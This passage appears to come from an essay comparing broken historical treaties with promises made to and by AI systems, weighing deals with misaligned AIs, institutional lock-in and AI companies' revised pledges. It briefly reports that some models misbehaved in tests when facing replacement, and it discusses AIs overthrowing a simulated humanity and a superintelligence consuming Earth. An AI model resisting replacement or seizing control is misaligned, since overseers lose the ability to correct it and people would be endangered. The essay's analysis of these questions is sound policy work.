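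An AI would also have trouble finding out what humans were really doing. Developers control what it sees and remembers, and they often test it with invented scenarios, a problem that Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* addresses. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* suggests that companies adopt public rules about when they will tell AIs the truth, so that later models can find a record of them, though it acknowledges that a company could fake the record. Māori chiefs had a milder version of this problem in 1840, when they relied on the Crown's side to tell them what the English text meant.

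*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can finish soon over ones that depend on what humans do much later. The treaty record supports this. The Army left its forts within months of the Fort Laramie treaty, and Ngāi Tahu received most of its settlement money at the start. The promises that failed were more often ones that a later government had to keep.

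Finnveden also advises against threatening or punishing AIs. Matolcsi argues that a deterrence pledge isn't a threat, because even an AI that refused could keep running on a server. That seems right as long as the AI would be no worse off than without the offer. But a benefit can later become a threat, as the Sioux rations did when Congress used them to force a land sale once the Sioux had no other food.

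### Where the comparison breaks down

Settlers broke treaties largely because they wanted the land. A simulated AI has no land to take, so a future civilisation that cheated it would gain only the resources promised as its reward. The comparison better fits a superintelligence's promises to humans. Matolcsi notes that the fastest way for an AI to expand might be to use the whole Earth as a factory, which could make the planet uninhabitable. As with the Black Hills, whether the stronger side keeps its promise depends on how much it wants the land at the time.

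American officials often thought of Indians as inferior, which made it easier to break promises to them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the Europeans' moral instincts may have stopped applying to strangers. People may find it even easier to dismiss AIs, particularly if they don't believe AIs can suffer. Voters might well also resent giving the reward in Matolcsi's scheme to an AI that had overthrown a simulated humanity, possibly killing people in the process. An AI, on the other hand, might be indifferent to humans rather than contemptuous of them.

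Legal redress would be harder for AIs to get than it was for the Sioux, who won their case in 1980 because the tribe had survived, kept pursuing its claim and eventually found a court that would hear it. AIs aren't legal persons and can't sue. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that both sides would have more to gain from many small trades than from conflict. A Redwood proposal suggests a foundation whose trustees would hold payments for an AI. Either proposal might help while human courts still had power over the parties, but neither would do much against an AI that had already taken control.

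The speed of change matters too. The Sioux had eight years between the treaty and the war, and the Cherokee had nearly five decades between the guarantee of 1791 and removal. That gave them time to find allies and lawyers, though they still lost their land. Rapid improvement in AI could shift the balance of power before anyone went to court. But a short transition might also help a promise last, because the people who made it would still be alive when it came due.

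### Commitments that machines enforce

The strongest reason to discount the treaty record is that advanced AI might change how long institutions can keep a commitment. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that human institutions drift because people die, forget and reinterpret what their predecessors wanted. An institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a human can, could store its goals exactly, compare many copies to catch errors, and replace any AI whose behaviour had strayed. They think such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years, unless a stronger rival overthrew it.

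*Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means and treating their answers as final. An institution like this could have settled several of the treaty disputes, such as what Robinson and the chiefs meant by their clause on raising the annuity, or whether a medicine chest was supposed to stand for medical care. It would also have considered an increase every few years, which the Crown failed to do for almost a century and a half. Applying the lock-in argument to treaties is an inference, since it concerns values and institutions in general.

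The argument is about what would be technically possible, so somebody would still have to choose to lock in a particular promise. Congress could have given the Sioux much stronger protection in 1868, but it did not want to bind itself that tightly, and a government or company with a decisive lead in AI may not want to either. The weaker party would also have to check that the machine would enforce the promise. Humans or AIs would face the used-car problem again if the other side had designed the machine.

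Preserving a promise exactly isn't always an advantage. The Waitangi chiefs signed a text that differed from the English one, and a perfect record would preserve that difference without resolving it. The Six Nations' annual payment would stay at $4,500 however much prices rose. An enforcer that could never be persuaded to change a promise might keep enforcing one that had become useless to both sides, unless they had given it a procedure for releasing them.

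Lock-in could also preserve a breach. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that if people divide up the star systems early on, the first division will strongly influence who holds them from then on. Even if some owners later traded or gave systems away, an AI or a group of humans left out at the start would probably stay out. Ngāi Tahu first complained about their land in 1849 and got a proper hearing more than a century later, after New Zealand's laws and attitudes had changed. If the institutions that divided the stars could no longer change, a late complaint might never get a hearing.

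## Would a civilisation transformed by AI still owe what was promised before?

Suppose nobody locks anything in, and the people who inherit a promise from the 2020s can argue about whether it still binds them. For example, an AI company might promise today to give the public a tenth of its profits once AI does most of the world's work. Thirty years later, AI does most of the work and the company is vast, but its directors say the world has changed too much for the promise to count.

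Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties limits when a state may cite changed circumstances, and it offers a way to test whether promises made before advanced AI still bind. It covers only treaties between states, so applying it to a company's public pledge, which is often not even a contract, is reasoning by analogy.

### Testing the directors' excuse

The directors can't say that AI took them by surprise, because the promise was about AI. Nobody at Waitangi in 1840 was planning for the welfare state, but anyone who makes a pledge for the transition to advanced AI expects the world to change enormously.

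The directors might do better to argue that they did not foresee the details. A company can foresee that AI will do most of the work without foreseeing that forty rivals will share the profits. But as in the Danube case, if the pledge included rules for adjusting it, the company would have fewer unforeseen changes to cite.

The company would also have helped cause the change. That doesn't defeat its argument, because the clean-hands rule covers only changes that result from a breach, and building AI usually breaks no promise. But if the company had also promised to go slowly, and set off a race by breaking that promise, it could hardly cite the race as a reason to drop its other promises.

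In Waldron's example, the raiders could keep drinking at the waterhole because they would otherwise have died of thirst. A much richer civilisation would not have that excuse. If an economy of 100 grows to 10,000, giving away a tenth of it leaves 9,000, which is 90 times the original total. But need could return if the number of claimants grew faster than wealth. AIs can be copied cheaply, and if they turned out to have needs that matter morally, the population might grow a thousandfold while wealth grew a hundredfold. The average share would then fall to a tenth of what it had been, and Waldron's argument might apply to star systems much as it does to waterholes. Land on Earth also won't grow with the economy, so a promise of a particular coastline is less secure than a promise of money.

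Replacing every director would not release the company from its promises, just as a new king doesn't release a state from its treaties. It is harder to say who is owed if the promise was made to an AI. If the developer retrains the AI or runs a million copies of it, it isn't obvious which version or copy should receive what was promised.

Some pledges fail because the people making them lack the authority, as the signers at New Echota did. Those who promise an AI ten planets can commit only what they or their willing heirs will own. A company that pledged a share of "humanity's" resources would be promising other people's property, and later generations could reject the pledge even if circumstances had not changed.

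The directors' best argument is probably that ideas about government have changed, as they did before the Ottoman capitulations ended. Suppose that when the pledge falls due, the state already taxes AI profits heavily and pays everyone a comfortable income. The directors could then say their pledge was a stopgap for a state that couldn't do this. Their argument would be reasonable if the state's payments already included at least as much of the company's profits as the pledge would have given the public. If they included less, the public would still be missing part of what the company promised.

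A pledge can also become useless in its original form. A promise to retrain workers does little good when there are no jobs to train them for. As with the medicine chest in Treaty 6, it seems better to ask what the training was for, presumably to give people a living, than to say the promise has lapsed. Fading attachment, another of Waldron's grounds, hardly applies to money that nobody has received yet.

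### OpenAI's limit on profits

AI companies have already revised some of their pledges. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, according to *An Open Letter* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring. OpenAI capped investors' profits, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The worry was that a company that built AGI might end up with much of the world's wealth. In 2020 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that this was "not okay for one group of investors to have".

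In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that it would drop the limit. Altman said the limit had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many AGI companies. He also wrote that serving everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps trillions, a sum the founders had not imagined. According to Fortune (2025), he told reporters that demand for AI was much greater than the company had expected.

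This is close to a formal plea of changed circumstances, and parts of it are fair. But OpenAI had long considered that others might build AGI. An early statement of its mission, quoted in the open letter, said that helping others to do so safely would also count as success. The International Court of Justice also reads Article 62 as requiring that the change make the obligation more burdensome, and the rise of competitors does little to make this one so. If competition keeps profits low, investors never reach the limit, so it costs them nothing. The limit matters only if one company makes enormous profits, which is the situation it was meant for.

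The need for capital is a better argument, because a limit on profits can deter investors even if their returns are unlikely to reach it. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of the company's unusual governance.

In exchange, the nonprofit received shares in the new company. To see what difference this could make, suppose, using invented figures, that the old limit let investors keep 300 in total and that the nonprofit now owns a quarter of the company.

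| Total profit | Nonprofit's share under the limit | Nonprofit's share as owner of a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 50 |
| 400 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 9,700 | 2,500 |

The nonprofit does better from the shares if OpenAI is moderately successful and much worse if it is wildly successful. So the public gave up most in the outcome Altman worried about in 2020.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware also influenced the change, however. OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have left the nonprofit to run charitable projects while the new company controlled the business. OpenAI gave up that plan after talks with both attorneys general and civic leaders. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, lists concessions on the use of charitable assets, safety and keeping the company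 in California. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain concluded that the final terms met many of their concerns, though far from all. They stressed that the attorneys general had required most of the improvements, so OpenAI risks legal action if it drops them.

This looks more like a renegotiated treaty than supersession, with public officials acting for the people who were owed something. Whether they got enough is a separate matter. The agreement required the nonprofit to appoint a director who did not also sit on the company's board, and the nonprofit did so in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year, says this still left only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors off the company's board. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

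### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of safeguards that more capable models would require and committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet them. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a policy without that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

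- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.
- Politics had turned towards competitiveness, and governments had acted slowly on safety.
- One company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if careful developers paused while others did not, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism.

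Anthropic had foreseen the competition, because it had already written rules for it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research group GovAI, traces how those rules widened. The 2023 rules allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic never announced that either situation had occurred. In its 2026 policy, it wrote of the race it described that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a change it expected.

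The uncertainty of the tests seems to have surprised Anthropic, but it did not make the promise much harder to keep. When the company couldn't rule out that a model was dangerous, as in May 2025, it added the safeguards anyway. The difficulty of building the strictest safeguards is a weaker excuse, because Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not build them, and it could always have done so, though pausing would have been expensive.

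Anthropic's best defence is that keeping the promise might have hurt the people it was meant to protect, so the promise would no longer meet all of Sidgwick's conditions for one that clearly binds. If a pause would hand the lead to careless developers, the public might not want one. But Anthropic made that judgment itself, and it had a great deal to gain from reaching that conclusion.

It is also unclear whether the company was relying on changed circumstances at all. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi notes that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks the old approach was an error. A promise that was unwise from the start is different from one that events have overtaken. Someone who makes a foolish promise usually has to ask for release or at least make amends.

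The same post argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. It quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. He thinks the policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held to account. The blogger also recalls that many people believed Anthropic would not push AI capabilities forward, though it may never have strictly promised this. If it did, the clean-hands rule would count heavily against it, because by 2026 its models were among the most advanced in the world and their success was part of the race it cited.

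Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. They had doubted that it would ever pause, and they think admitting this is better than keeping a commitment it would not honour. They still worry that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar policies, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

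In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks without being obliged to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", but says the company would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes do voluntarily what it no longer promises. It is weak evidence about a long or costly pause, since the company's shares rose about 7 per cent after the announcement.

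### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record their preferences, but did not promise to act on them. Its stated reasons were that some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, that users and researchers valued old models, and that the models might have interests that matter morally.

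Anthropic has not revised this promise. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic also kept Opus 3 available to users, but The Decoder notes that the company made no similar commitment for later models. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi, the blogger who criticised the pause decision, called the promises excellent first steps and wanted more done to preserve access.

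The transition to advanced AI should not easily excuse anyone from a promise to store an AI's files. Storage is cheap, and economic growth would make it cheaper. Keeping the files could also matter a great deal to anyone who had promised to reward that AI later.

The promise's weak point is that it covers only the company's lifetime. The transition could bring a merger, a bankruptcy or a government takeover, and the promise doesn't specify who would keep the files after any of them. It could also lose its value without anyone breaking it, if the weights survived but nobody kept the software needed to run them. A genuine change of circumstances might also make deleting an old model safer than keeping it, for example if thieves became able to steal any stored model and this one could help them build weapons. Even then, it would probably be better to move the weights somewhere more secure.

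### Drafting a pledge to survive the transition

These cases and the treaties suggest four precautions for anyone drafting a pledge. They are inferences from a small number of examples.

A pledge should name a date or event that ends it, and who takes it over if the company merges or closes. Interim deadlines also help, because outsiders can check them. OpenAI met its one-year deadline for a new director. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October 2026, nearly three months early, the company met a goal for testing its own safeguards. But companies tend to set deadlines for things they expect to achieve, so these successes are weak evidence that they will keep harder promises.

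**A pledge should state how it will adjust, and someone other than the pledger should decide the adjustments.** A pledge of $1 billion a year is 2 per cent of a revenue of $50 billion, but only 0.02 per cent of a revenue of $5 trillion. A pledge of 2 per cent would then be worth $100 billion a year, and the directors would have far more reason to fight it. A modest fixed minimum plus a small percentage might be a reasonable compromise. The Crown's duty to consider raising the Robinson annuities shows what can happen when the party that pays also chooses the amount. Anthropic's exceptions for reckless rivals had the same flaw, because the company decided when they applied and could rewrite them. Under the 2026 policy, its board only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, before approving changes. Requiring the trust's consent would be a stronger protection.

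**A promise to humanity should name someone who can sue over it and agree to changes.** Otherwise, nobody in particular can enforce it. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reports that Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, lost a $150 billion suit over its change of direction, whereas the attorneys general won concessions through negotiation. Naming someone can also help the company that made the promise. When Anthropic decided that its promise to pause was a mistake, nobody could release it, so it could only keep the promise or drop it. Trustees for the public could have agreed to a change, perhaps in return for stricter outside review.

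**Paying part of a pledge early can help protect it.** Early payment helped to secure Ngāi Tahu's settlement. OpenAI's nonprofit now holds shares, which would be harder for its partner company to take back than a claim on future profits. Paying early is difficult when the wealth is still hypothetical, but shares partly solve this because their value rises with the company's. A company that wants to share its AI profits in 2050 could put some of its shares in a public trust today, and later directors could not recover them just by rewriting a policy.
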